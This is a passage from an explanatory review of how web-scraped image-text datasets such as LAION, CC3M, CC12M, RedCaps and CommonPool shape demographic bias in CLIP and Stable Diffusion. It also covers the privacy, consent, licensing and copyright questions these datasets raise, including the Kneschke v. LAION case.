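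$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{(-0.2)^2 + 0.4^2 + (-0.2)^2}{(-0.8)^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^2} = 1 - \frac{0.24}{0.96} = 0.75$$

The line therefore accounts for three quarters of the variation between these occupations. For the 2,261 real categories, *R*² was 0.71 when the pictures of men and women came from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other sets of pictures. The other list of categories gave a weaker fit, probably because it includes general adjectives that often describe things other than people.

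The researchers gave the image generator Stable Diffusion prompts such as "A picture of a sailor" and collected up to 100 usable pictures per category, each showing one person. The share of women in the generated pictures correlated with the share in LAION-400M, with an *R*² of 0.64 for one version of the model and 0.63 for another. Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of LAION-5B, so this comparison relies on the two datasets being similar.

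### What the fit leaves open

Girrbach and colleagues say that 60 to 70 per cent of gender bias can be predicted from the data. That percentage refers to differences between categories, not the total amount of bias. In the example, *R*² would stay at 0.75 if all three scores were doubled, or if 1 were subtracted from each so that every occupation leaned towards men. A model could therefore greatly exaggerate the bias in its data, and its scores would still fit the line well.

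A close fit also doesn't prove that the share of women caused the model's score. Pictures of nurses differ from pictures of carpenters in clothes, tools and backgrounds as well as gender, and the model learns from all of these. The ready-made CLIP component that processes Stable Diffusion's prompts is another source of bias. The gender labels could also inflate the fit. One of the models that helped label LAION-400M also labelled the generated pictures, so if it treats a hard hat as a sign of a man, it makes the same mistake in both sets.

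Some of the unexplained part may come from indirect associations. If "librarian" often occurs in captions with "teacher", and pictures of teachers mostly show women, the model may associate librarians with women too, even if equal numbers of men and women appear as librarians. Girrbach and colleagues left this possibility for later work. They found that fitting curves instead of a straight line improved *R*² by only one to three percentage points, so the straight line is not the main limitation. Training details and label errors could also contribute.

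The same analysis for race was inconclusive because each category had too few pictures of people who were not labelled White. If a category has 100 usable pictures and three of them show people from one group, a single wrong label would change that group's share by a third.

### Testing models on people from CC3M

Garcia and colleagues used their hand-made labels for people in CC3M images to test three kinds of model, starting with two captioning models, OFA and ClipCap. They removed gendered words such as "woman" and "his" from the captions, then trained a classifier to guess the pictured person's gender from the remaining words. The classifier scored 74.7 per cent on OFA's captions and 76.7 per cent on ClipCap's, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing, so the captions described men and women differently even without the gendered words.

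Most of that difference was already in the data. The models' captions scored only 2.0 and 2.7 points higher than the original captions, which is close to the variation between repeated runs. For age, the models added more, 7.9 and 6.2 points. For skin tone, ClipCap's captions were more biased than the originals and OFA's were less biased.

The researchers also gave OpenAI's CLIP each picture and checked whether the right caption was among its five best matches out of several thousand. CLIP found the right caption for 53.2 per cent of pictures of men, the larger group, and 49.8 per cent of pictures of women. It also found the right caption for 54.1 per cent of people with darker skin and 50.6 per cent of those with lighter skin, even though the lighter-skinned group was ten times as large. Garcia and colleagues suggest that writers mention skin colour more often when it is dark, which would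 make those captions easier to match. But with only 318 pictures of people with darker skin, the difference could be due to chance.

Age made a larger difference, with results ranging from 65.4 per cent for babies and children down to 46.7 per cent for adults aged 30 to 64. Adults were the largest age group and had the worst result, so adding more pictures of a group may not be enough to improve a model's performance on it.

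The third test used CC3M captions as prompts for Stable Diffusion, whose safety filter flagged 36 of the 4,614 generated pictures as unsuitable. Women made up 35 per cent of the original pictures but 52 per cent of those whose captions produced flagged pictures, which suggests a bias in the generator or the filter. With only 36 flagged pictures, the margin of error is about 18 points, so the 17-point difference could just about be due to chance.

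Garcia and colleagues also checked 100 pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from prompts with neutral words such as "person". They counted 47.4 per cent men and 35.5 per cent women, and about twice as many people with lighter skin as with darker skin. Both imbalances are smaller than in CC3M, but Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION's pictures rather than CC3M's. Men made up 57 per cent of the generated people who were given a gender, close to the 55 per cent in LAION-400M.

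### Removing near-duplicates

The best way to test whether data causes a bias is to change the data, retrain the model and compare the results. Slyman, Lee and colleagues did this with LAION-400M in *FairDeDup* to study deduplication, a common way of cutting training costs. The standard method, SemDeDup, groups similar images, finds near-duplicates within each group and keeps one of each, regardless of who the images show.

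The FairDeDup paper compares three CLIP models, one trained on the full dataset, one on the half that SemDeDup kept, and one on a subset chosen with a different rule for which duplicates to keep. Under this rule, FairDeDup compares each image with 110 descriptions of people that combine age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. Within each group of similar images, it finds the description that the images already kept match least well, then keeps the duplicate that best matches that description.

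All three models recognised ordinary objects almost equally well. The researchers then tested them on photographs of people in 52 roles, mostly occupations. The table shows the percentage-point gaps between groups in how often each model recognised the right role.

| Groups compared | Full dataset | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine, average gap | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
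| Masculine and feminine, largest gap | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Lighter and darker skin, average gap | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Lighter and darker skin, largest gap | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger, average gap | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Middle-aged and older, average gap | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |

Removing duplicates widened the gender gaps and had mixed effects on the skin-tone and age gaps. FairDeDup reduced most of the gaps compared with SemDeDup but widened the average gap between middle-aged and younger people. One explanation is that common kinds of picture have more near-duplicates, but a check in the FairDeDup paper on a smaller labelled collection suggests the opposite. SemDeDup lowered the share of people not labelled masculine from 32.9 to 31.9 per cent, and FairDeDup brought it back up to 32.3.

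Many of the differences between the models are small, and the researchers report only one model for each version of the data. The two models with half the data also trained for half as many steps, and this shorter training could itself have affected the differences.

### Rebalancing the data

In *CLIP the Bias* (2024), Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion examples from WebLI, a Google collection of web images and text. They trained some on the original data and others on a version with equal numbers of men and women and no correlation between gender and occupation.

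Balancing the data reduced two kinds of bias. The first was a general tendency to favour "man" over "woman" for pictures that gave no reason to choose either. This depended mostly on the data a model saw last, so using balanced data for just the final tenth of training reduced it substantially. The second was the association between gender and occupations, which changed gradually with the amount of balanced data, whether that data came first or last.

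These results are stronger causal evidence than the LAION-400M regression because the researchers changed the data. The results also show why balancing occupations may not be enough. A model could still associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. When the researchers also removed correlations between gender and objects such as computers and briefcases, the general preference for men was smaller than with simple balancing, but the bias about occupations was larger. They think the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once. They conclude that balancing helps but does not ensure that the model behaves fairly on other tasks.

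### Changing CC3M's captions or pictures

In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) gave pretrained models one more pass through CC3M or COCO, gradually replacing gendered words in the captions with neutral ones, so that "A woman walking her dog" became "A person walking their dog". For most of the models, this narrowed the gaps between groups in answering questions about images and matching images with text, with little loss of accuracy. How much a model exaggerated bias after pretraining did not predict how much it did so after fine-tuning, so testing only the pretrained model can be misleading.

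In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024), Chen, Hirota and colleagues trained CLIP models on versions of CC3M that kept the captions but replaced between 20 and 100 per cent of the pictures with ones Stable Diffusion had generated from them. As the share of generated pictures rose, the gap in how well the models found the right image widened between age groups, narrowed between men and women, and stayed about the same between skin tones. About half of the results showed no clear trend. The researchers suspect that blurred faces in the generated pictures gave the models less information about gender. If so, the gender gap narrowed because of a fault that newer image generators may not have.

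### Whether CC12M produces less biased models

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared 131 existing CLIP models in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. They used a score like *d* to measure whether a model associated one group more than another with pleasant words and pictures. The training dataset predicted the scores, but the model's design and size did not. Models trained on CC12M had some of the lowest scores. Those trained on LAION's data scored 0.33 higher on average, and those trained on data filtered by a neural network scored 0.61 higher.

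The researchers suggest that replacing names with PERSON may have helped, since names can indicate gender and race. They did not test this, and CC12M also differs from the other datasets in many other ways. Their average includes associations unrelated to people, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects, and better models showed these associations more strongly. Some of CC12M's apparent advantage may therefore come from its models being weaker and having learned less overall.

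No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have retrained a model on a rebalanced or recaptioned version of CC12M and measured its bias. *Rewriting History* (2025) uses a similar design for language models, swapping "he" and "she" in documents about particular professions before retraining. For CC12M, researchers could train the same model twice on the same pictures, once with the original alt-text and once with the PixelProse captions. Testing the effect of replacing names with PERSON would require another dataset, because Google never released the original names. Researchers could instead replace the names in part of LAION's data and compare a model trained on those captions with one trained on the originals.

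## Personal data, consent and removal

Google replaced names in CC12M's captions to protect the people in the pictures, but its program had no step for asking them whether they wanted to be in the dataset. The program that collected Reddit posts for RedCaps had no such step either.

Several people can have an interest in the same picture. Suppose a bakery hires a photographer to take pictures of its cakes at a wedding, then uploads one to its website that shows the couple cutting the cake. The photographer, who probably owns the copyright, let the bakery use the picture, and the bakery chose to publish it, but the couple may have agreed only to have it taken. None of them agreed to its use as training data.

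Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, distinguish the person pictured from whoever made the picture, because privacy law centres on the first and copyright usually belongs to the second. They point out that the person pictured may not know the image is online.

Much of RedCaps probably consists of images like a Reddit user's photograph of their own cat, where the uploader holds the copyright and no person is pictured. Desai and colleagues state that the images legally belong to Reddit users, but people also post pictures they found elsewhere.

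### What Reddit users agreed to

RedCaps comes with a datasheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's origins and proper uses. In it, Desai and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit users did not explicitly consent to being in the dataset and that nobody notified them. The team did not seek a formal ethics review or analyse how the dataset might affect the people in it. They argue that users had agreed to make their posts public and available through Reddit's API, which the team used to collect the posts, but concede that this consent did not extend to training large neural networks.

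The datasheet says notifying users was impractical because Reddit would have blocked millions of identical private messages as spam. But the posts came from only 350 communities, so the team could have contacted the moderators or asked to post a notice in each one. This would have missed people who had left, but it would have given current members a chance to object.

An ethics review might not have changed much. Hong and colleagues' audit involved inspecting strangers' identity documents, but their university's review board did not consider it research on human subjects because the data came from the web.

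Every RedCaps record includes the poster's username, a link to the post, and both the original and cleaned titles. The team replaced social media handles in the cleaned titles partly for privacy, but anyone can still read them in the originals. The link can also reveal most of the title, as it does in the record that Hugging Face displays.

Desai and colleagues accept that a username could lead to someone's identity, but respond that the information is already public and is no easier to search in RedCaps than on Reddit. That is reasonable for a single post. However, anyone with the full table can quickly collect what one person posted across hundreds of communities over thirteen years. Together, pictures of a home, a bicycle and a local park could identify someone even if no single post does.

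### What deleting a post removes

Deleting a post from Reddit does not remove its title and image URL from copies of RedCaps that people have already downloaded. Desai and colleagues are therefore only partly right that users keep full control of their data because deleted posts disappear from RedCaps automatically.

| Part of the record | After the user deletes the Reddit post |
|---|---|
| Image on Reddit's server | New downloads should fail |
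| Image on Imgur or Flickr | May stay online until the user deletes it there |
| Title, username and post link | Remain in the RedCaps file |
| Images that researchers have already saved | Remain |
| Models trained on the image | Do not change |

Deleting a Reddit post prevents some new copies but does not remove existing ones. After the deletion, RedCaps reveals more than Reddit does, because its file still links the username to the title. Few people would use this method. According to the datasheet, users very rarely delete posts more than six months old, and people who don't know about RedCaps have no reason to delete a post because of it.

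The team also offered a form for requesting the removal of any record that was potentially harmful, for example because it violated someone's privacy. This could work better than deleting the post, since it would remove the whole record and someone other than the uploader could ask. However, the team planned to make the removals in yearly updates and take the old versions offline a few weeks later. The official download tool still points to version 1.0, and Hugging Face still lists 12,011,111 records, the same number as at release. RedCaps therefore seems to have been neither updated nor withdrawn, and records that people asked to have removed may still be in the available version.

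### Hiding names or faces

CC12M hides most names but leaves faces visible, whereas CommonPool blurs faces by default and keeps names in the captions.

Replacing names in CC12M makes it harder to search the captions for a particular person and harder for a model to learn which name belongs to which face. This protection is worthwhile, since Google's software found a name to replace in about a quarter of the captions. But a friend or a face-recognition program could still recognise someone in a picture, and the image's URL may contain the name that Google removed from the caption.

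A caption can still identify someone after their name is replaced with PERSON. If a caption reads "PERSON, mayor of Toronto, opens the market" and also gives the date, readers can easily work out who the mayor is. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Conceptual 12M* describes software that looked only for people's names, so it would not have removed a phone number or home address.

CommonPool blurs faces, but a caption may still name the person whose face is blurred. Users can also turn the blurring off when they download the images. The released table gives the position of every face the detector found so that the download program can blur it. Hong and colleagues point out that anyone can use the same positions to extract the faces.

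### Identity documents and résumés in CommonPool

To find personal data in CommonPool, Hong and colleagues downloaded its 12.8-million-pair version in April 2025. They extracted any writing in the images with text-recognition software, then used Microsoft's Presidio program to search this text and the captions for names, addresses and identity numbers. Presidio often flagged random strings of digits as account numbers, so the researchers inspected the flagged examples and counted only those they could confirm.

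CommonPool contained images of credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates. One social security number was on a military document that someone had posted to a social media account under the same name. CommonPool's copy came from a different website, so deleting the original post would not have removed it.

To count résumés more carefully, the researchers searched the text in the images for words such as "curriculum vitae" and were able to download 3,634 of the matches. Of these, 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that was not obviously fake. For 168 of the 805, the researchers found an online profile or news report with the same name and at least three matching details, such as a job title or graduation year.

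The sample is a thousandth of CommonPool, so 168 résumés correspond to about 168,000 in the full pool. The researchers give a range of 136,000 to 200,000, which matches

$$1{,}000 \times \left(168 \pm 2.5\sqrt{168}\right)$$

The researchers used a multiplier larger than the usual 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval because they were making several estimates at once. The range covers only résumés that they could link to someone online. All 805 résumés would correspond to about 805,000 images, though some of those may show invented people or be duplicates.

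Most of the 168 résumés included contact details, and some gave a person's religion, disability or criminal record. Some also included information about other people, such as the birth dates of the applicant's children. Of the 168, 134 came from Bing, Pinterest or SlideShare. Bing and Pinterest often show copies of pictures from elsewhere, so the applicant may not have uploaded the résumé to the site where CommonPool found it.

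Cameras can also add hidden information to image files. About 102,000 images in the sample had a location field. In a check of 5,000 of these, 28.6 per cent had a precise latitude and longitude, which suggests that about 29,000 images in the whole sample do. Around 6 per cent of those with a precise location also included someone's full name. Blurring faces does not remove this information.

### Faces that the blurring missed

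Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random images and compared the results with CommonPool's own face positions. In 1,445 images, Amazon's software found a face where CommonPool's detector had found none. The researchers looked at all of them and confirmed real human faces in 854. The others showed drawings or no face at all. For the full pool, this gives

$$\frac{854}{100{,}000} \times 12.8\text{ billion} \approx 109\text{ million images}$$

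with a range of 100 to 119 million. The true number could be higher, because the researchers checked only images in which Amazon's software had detected a face.

Most of the faces that the default blurring missed were smaller than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, and many would be hard to recognise. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. At that rate, the full pool would contain about 6 million images of children with unblurred faces.

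The detector missed about 4.5 per cent of the images in which Amazon's software found a face. That error rate leaves a great many people unprotected in a pool of 12.8 billion pairs, though it may be acceptable for a small collection.

These rates do not apply to CC12M or RedCaps, whose makers chose and filtered their images differently. But the same search would be feasible on CC12M, which is about the same size as the sample Hong and colleagues searched.

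### Whether public data is free to use

People who build scraped datasets often argue that the information was already public. Hong and colleagues reply that a person who shares something with one audience can reasonably object to its use for another purpose. One caption in CommonPool, a training dataset, names a high-school student who attended an LGBTQ event. The student had given the photograph to a news site for an interview.

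They also argue that scattered information has a kind of privacy because it is hard to find, and that collecting it in one place destroys that privacy. This loss of privacy is the main weakness in the RedCaps team's comparison with searching Reddit.

Hong and colleagues then examine three privacy laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal information even after someone has published it. An organisation needs a legal basis for using it, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the people concerned. Stricter rules cover sensitive information, including health and religion. These rules exempt details that people have clearly made public themselves, but the exemption would not cover a news photograph of someone's illness.

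California and Oregon exempt "publicly available" information from their privacy laws. For the exemption to cover something a person posted online, the organisation using it must have a reasonable basis for believing that the person lawfully made it public. Hong and colleagues argue that automated scraping cannot provide such a basis, because it cannot distinguish an intentional post from a leaked document.

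The argument is strongest for passports and children's medical details. It is weaker for much ordinary material, since someone who posts a picture on an open Reddit forum clearly means strangers to see it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some of CommonPool probably qualifies for the exemption. A developer could claim it for many of the pictures but not for the whole collection, so each picture would need its own assessment, which is impractical for billions of them.

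The laws also don't apply to everyone. California's law covers for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, so it would probably not cover a university that compiles a dataset for research. The GDPR makes allowances for research, but researchers must still protect the people in the data. A company that trains a commercial product on the same files is more likely to be covered.

### Licences for lists of pictures

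Dataset creators can license their lists of image URLs, but not the photographs those URLs link to. The license terms for the lists vary by dataset.

| Dataset | Licence or permission | Stated purpose or limits |
|---|---|---|
| RedCaps | CC BY 4.0 for the image metadata | Non-commercial research only; no identifying people or making decisions that affect them |
| CC12M | Free use for any purpose | None; Google would appreciate credit |
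| CommonPool | CC BY 4.0 for the table | Makers intended it for academic research |

CC BY 4.0 is a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse material, even commercially, if they credit the source. For RedCaps, Hugging Face reproduces both this licence and the team's ban on commercial use. A company that saw only the licence could reasonably think it was allowed to use the dataset in a product. CommonPool's makers similarly do not endorse commercial use but chose a licence that permits it.

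Google's terms for CC12M, as quoted by Hugging Face, permit use of "the dataset" for any purpose. That dataset consists of image addresses and captions. Photographers whose work is listed have not granted the same permission, though the terms are easy to misread as covering their images. Google provides the list without warranty and disclaims liability for damage from its use.

RedCaps users must also follow Reddit's terms, which have become stricter since the team collected the posts. In 2023, Reddit began charging for large-scale use of its API. In 2024 it agreed to supply posts to Google and OpenAI, and in 2025 it sued Anthropic and Perplexity, accusing them of taking its content without permission. These steps give Reddit more control over who trains on its users' posts without giving individual users a choice.

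### How quickly images disappear

DataComp's researchers successfully downloaded every CommonPool image when they built the pool in March 2023. By April 2025, Hong and colleagues could not download 21.4 per cent of the images in their sample. If images disappear at a constant rate *λ* per month, the share left after 25 months is

$$e^{-25\lambda} = 0.786 \;\Rightarrow\; \lambda \approx 0.0096$$

This is a loss of about 11 per cent a year, which would leave half of the images after six years.

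Download counts for other datasets give different rates. The figures below come from Girrbach and colleagues for LAION-400M, Garcia and colleagues for the first CC3M count, *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* for the second CC3M count, and Dominguez-Catena and colleagues for LAION-5B.

| Dataset and year of release | Year of count | Images obtained | Approximate loss per year |
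|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M, 2021 | 2022 | 94% | 6% |
| CommonPool, 2023 | 2025 | 79% | 11% |
| CC3M, 2018 | 2023 | 64% | 9% |
| CC3M, 2018 | 2026 | About half | 8% |
| LAION-5B, 2022 | 2026 | 46% | 18% |

For the last three rows, the year of the count is the year the paper was published. The researchers may have downloaded the images earlier, in which case the yearly loss was higher. The image at an address can also change after the dataset's release, so someone who downloads it later may get a different picture with the old caption.

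Most of these losses probably don't come from people withdrawing consent. In the CommonPool sample, 35.4 per cent of the failed downloads were dead links, and more than half of all failures involved websites that supplied no images at all. In another 19.0 per cent, the server refused access, which Hong and colleagues regard as an explicit refusal of consent to scraping. Some of those images still opened in a browser, so the server had probably blocked the download program. The website's owner may object to AI training, or may block all automated programs to save capacity.

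### Removal and reproducibility

The RedCaps team knew that missing images would make experiments harder to repeat, but considered it more important to let users opt out. The figures above suggest that releasing only image URLs is an inefficient way to do this, because researchers lose every image whose website shuts down, while images that people deliberately delete remain in saved copies.

Oh and colleagues' 2026 release has new captions for 11.5 million CC12M images, or 93 per cent of the original list. A fresh download would likely find far fewer images after five years, so they probably used an older saved copy. Such copies help reproducibility, but they can keep pictures in use long after people have removed them from the web.

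Dataset makers could instead publish numbered versions, remove records on request and ask users to delete older copies. Researchers could then say which version they used, and others could measure how much the removals affected the results. The RedCaps team planned something similar. This approach would still depend on users deleting their old copies. Comparing versions would also reveal which pictures had been removed, a problem LAION also faced with Re-LAION-5B.

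An opt-out also helps only those who know they are in a dataset. Hugging Face works with Spawning AI, a service that lets people search CommonPool and request removal. Hong and colleagues object that this makes each person responsible for finding and removing their own data. They describe someone who found their medical records in LAION-5B and asked LAION to remove them. A member of LAION replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

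### Kneschke v. LAION

The German photographer Robert Kneschke asked LAION to remove his pictures from its data in 2023 and received a similar reply. According to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024), LAION said it kept only links to publicly available images. Kneschke sued over one photograph.

The case depends on what LAION did before it published the links. In 2021 it downloaded a preview of the photograph from a stock agency's website and used software to check whether the photograph matched its description. It then kept the web address and the description but not the photograph. The agency's website had a notice banning automated programs.

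The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024, and the city's higher court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translated court announcement, the higher court considered the download a copy but found it lawful under two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to obtain information.

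The first exception applies to anyone, including companies, unless the copyright holder has reserved the right to such use. For works on the web, the reservation must be machine-readable. The agency's notice was in ordinary language, and the court found that Kneschke had not shown that a program could have read it in 2021.

The second exception covers research organisations with non-commercial aims, and a copyright holder cannot opt out of it. *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025) reports that the regional court had decided that offering a dataset free of charge is non-commercial, whatever other people later do with it. The higher court also counted building the dataset as applied research, because the process was methodical and meant to produce future knowledge. Kneschke would therefore have to defeat this exception even if he won the argument over the agency's notice.

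Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge confirmed that the download was a copy, which left the question of whether an exception applied. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one description is not data mining because data mining requires large amounts of data. This argument is difficult because the statute covers the analysis of "one or more" works.

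The court may ask the EU's Court of Justice to interpret the European rules behind the German law. *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) described the court as "poised" to do so. *Fotos für KI-Training* (Zeitgeistish, 2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date for the German court's decision, but a referral would delay the final ruling.

### Opt-outs that programs can read

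A second case, *Like Company v Google*, could affect what counts as a machine-readable opt-out in the EU. A Hungarian publisher is suing over the use of its articles by Google's Gemini chatbot. Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, gave his view in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026).

Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar considers AI training generally lawful under the EU's data-mining exception, provided developers have lawful access to the material and respect machine-readable opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which parts of a website to avoid, as an opt-out. He thinks ordinary terms of use could also be enough if current programs can reliably understand them. On that view, a notice like the stock agency's might count as an opt-out today even if it did not in 2021.

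The opinion does not bind the court, although judges often follow such advice. The judges may not decide this question, because Szpunar considers the part of the case about training inadmissible. He found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles.

Even if scrapers had to obey robots.txt, most people would have no direct choice, because only a website's owner controls the file. A Reddit user cannot change Reddit's robots.txt, and neither can someone who appears in another user's photograph. Opt-outs can also come too late. Common Crawl follows robots.txt, but CommonPool uses Common Crawl archives from 2014 to 2022, and many websites began to block AI scrapers only after that. Hong and colleagues found that CommonPool's download program ignores a website's current robots.txt file, though it respects opt-outs attached to individual images.

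### The case for research use

Researchers could not realistically ask millions of anonymous people for permission, and most pictures in RedCaps show things like cats, bread and houseplants, so using them in research is unlikely to harm anyone. Public datasets also let outsiders find problems. Nobody outside OpenAI could do an audit like Hong and colleagues' on the private data behind CLIP. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their findings might encourage companies to disclose even less.

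The main objection is that data released for research gets used for other purposes. LAION advised against using LAION-5B in finished products without careful study, but the makers of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney trained commercial image generators on parts of it. The Hamburg appeal court accepted commercial use as a natural result of making data open to everyone. That may be a sensible rule for copyright, but the case did not address the privacy of the people pictured.

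A research purpose is also a weak reason to publish personal details the research does not need. The captioning models trained on RedCaps used images, titles and subreddit names, but not usernames. The team could have replaced each username with a random code, which would still have let researchers count how many pictures each person contributed.

The codes would offer little protection while each record still linked to the original post, which showed the username. But without the link or the post's identifier, researchers could not easily check whether the user had deleted the post. The RedCaps team could have kept the links private, checked them regularly and published updated versions without the deleted posts. This would have protected users better than releasing the links, but someone would have had to maintain the dataset for as long as people used it.
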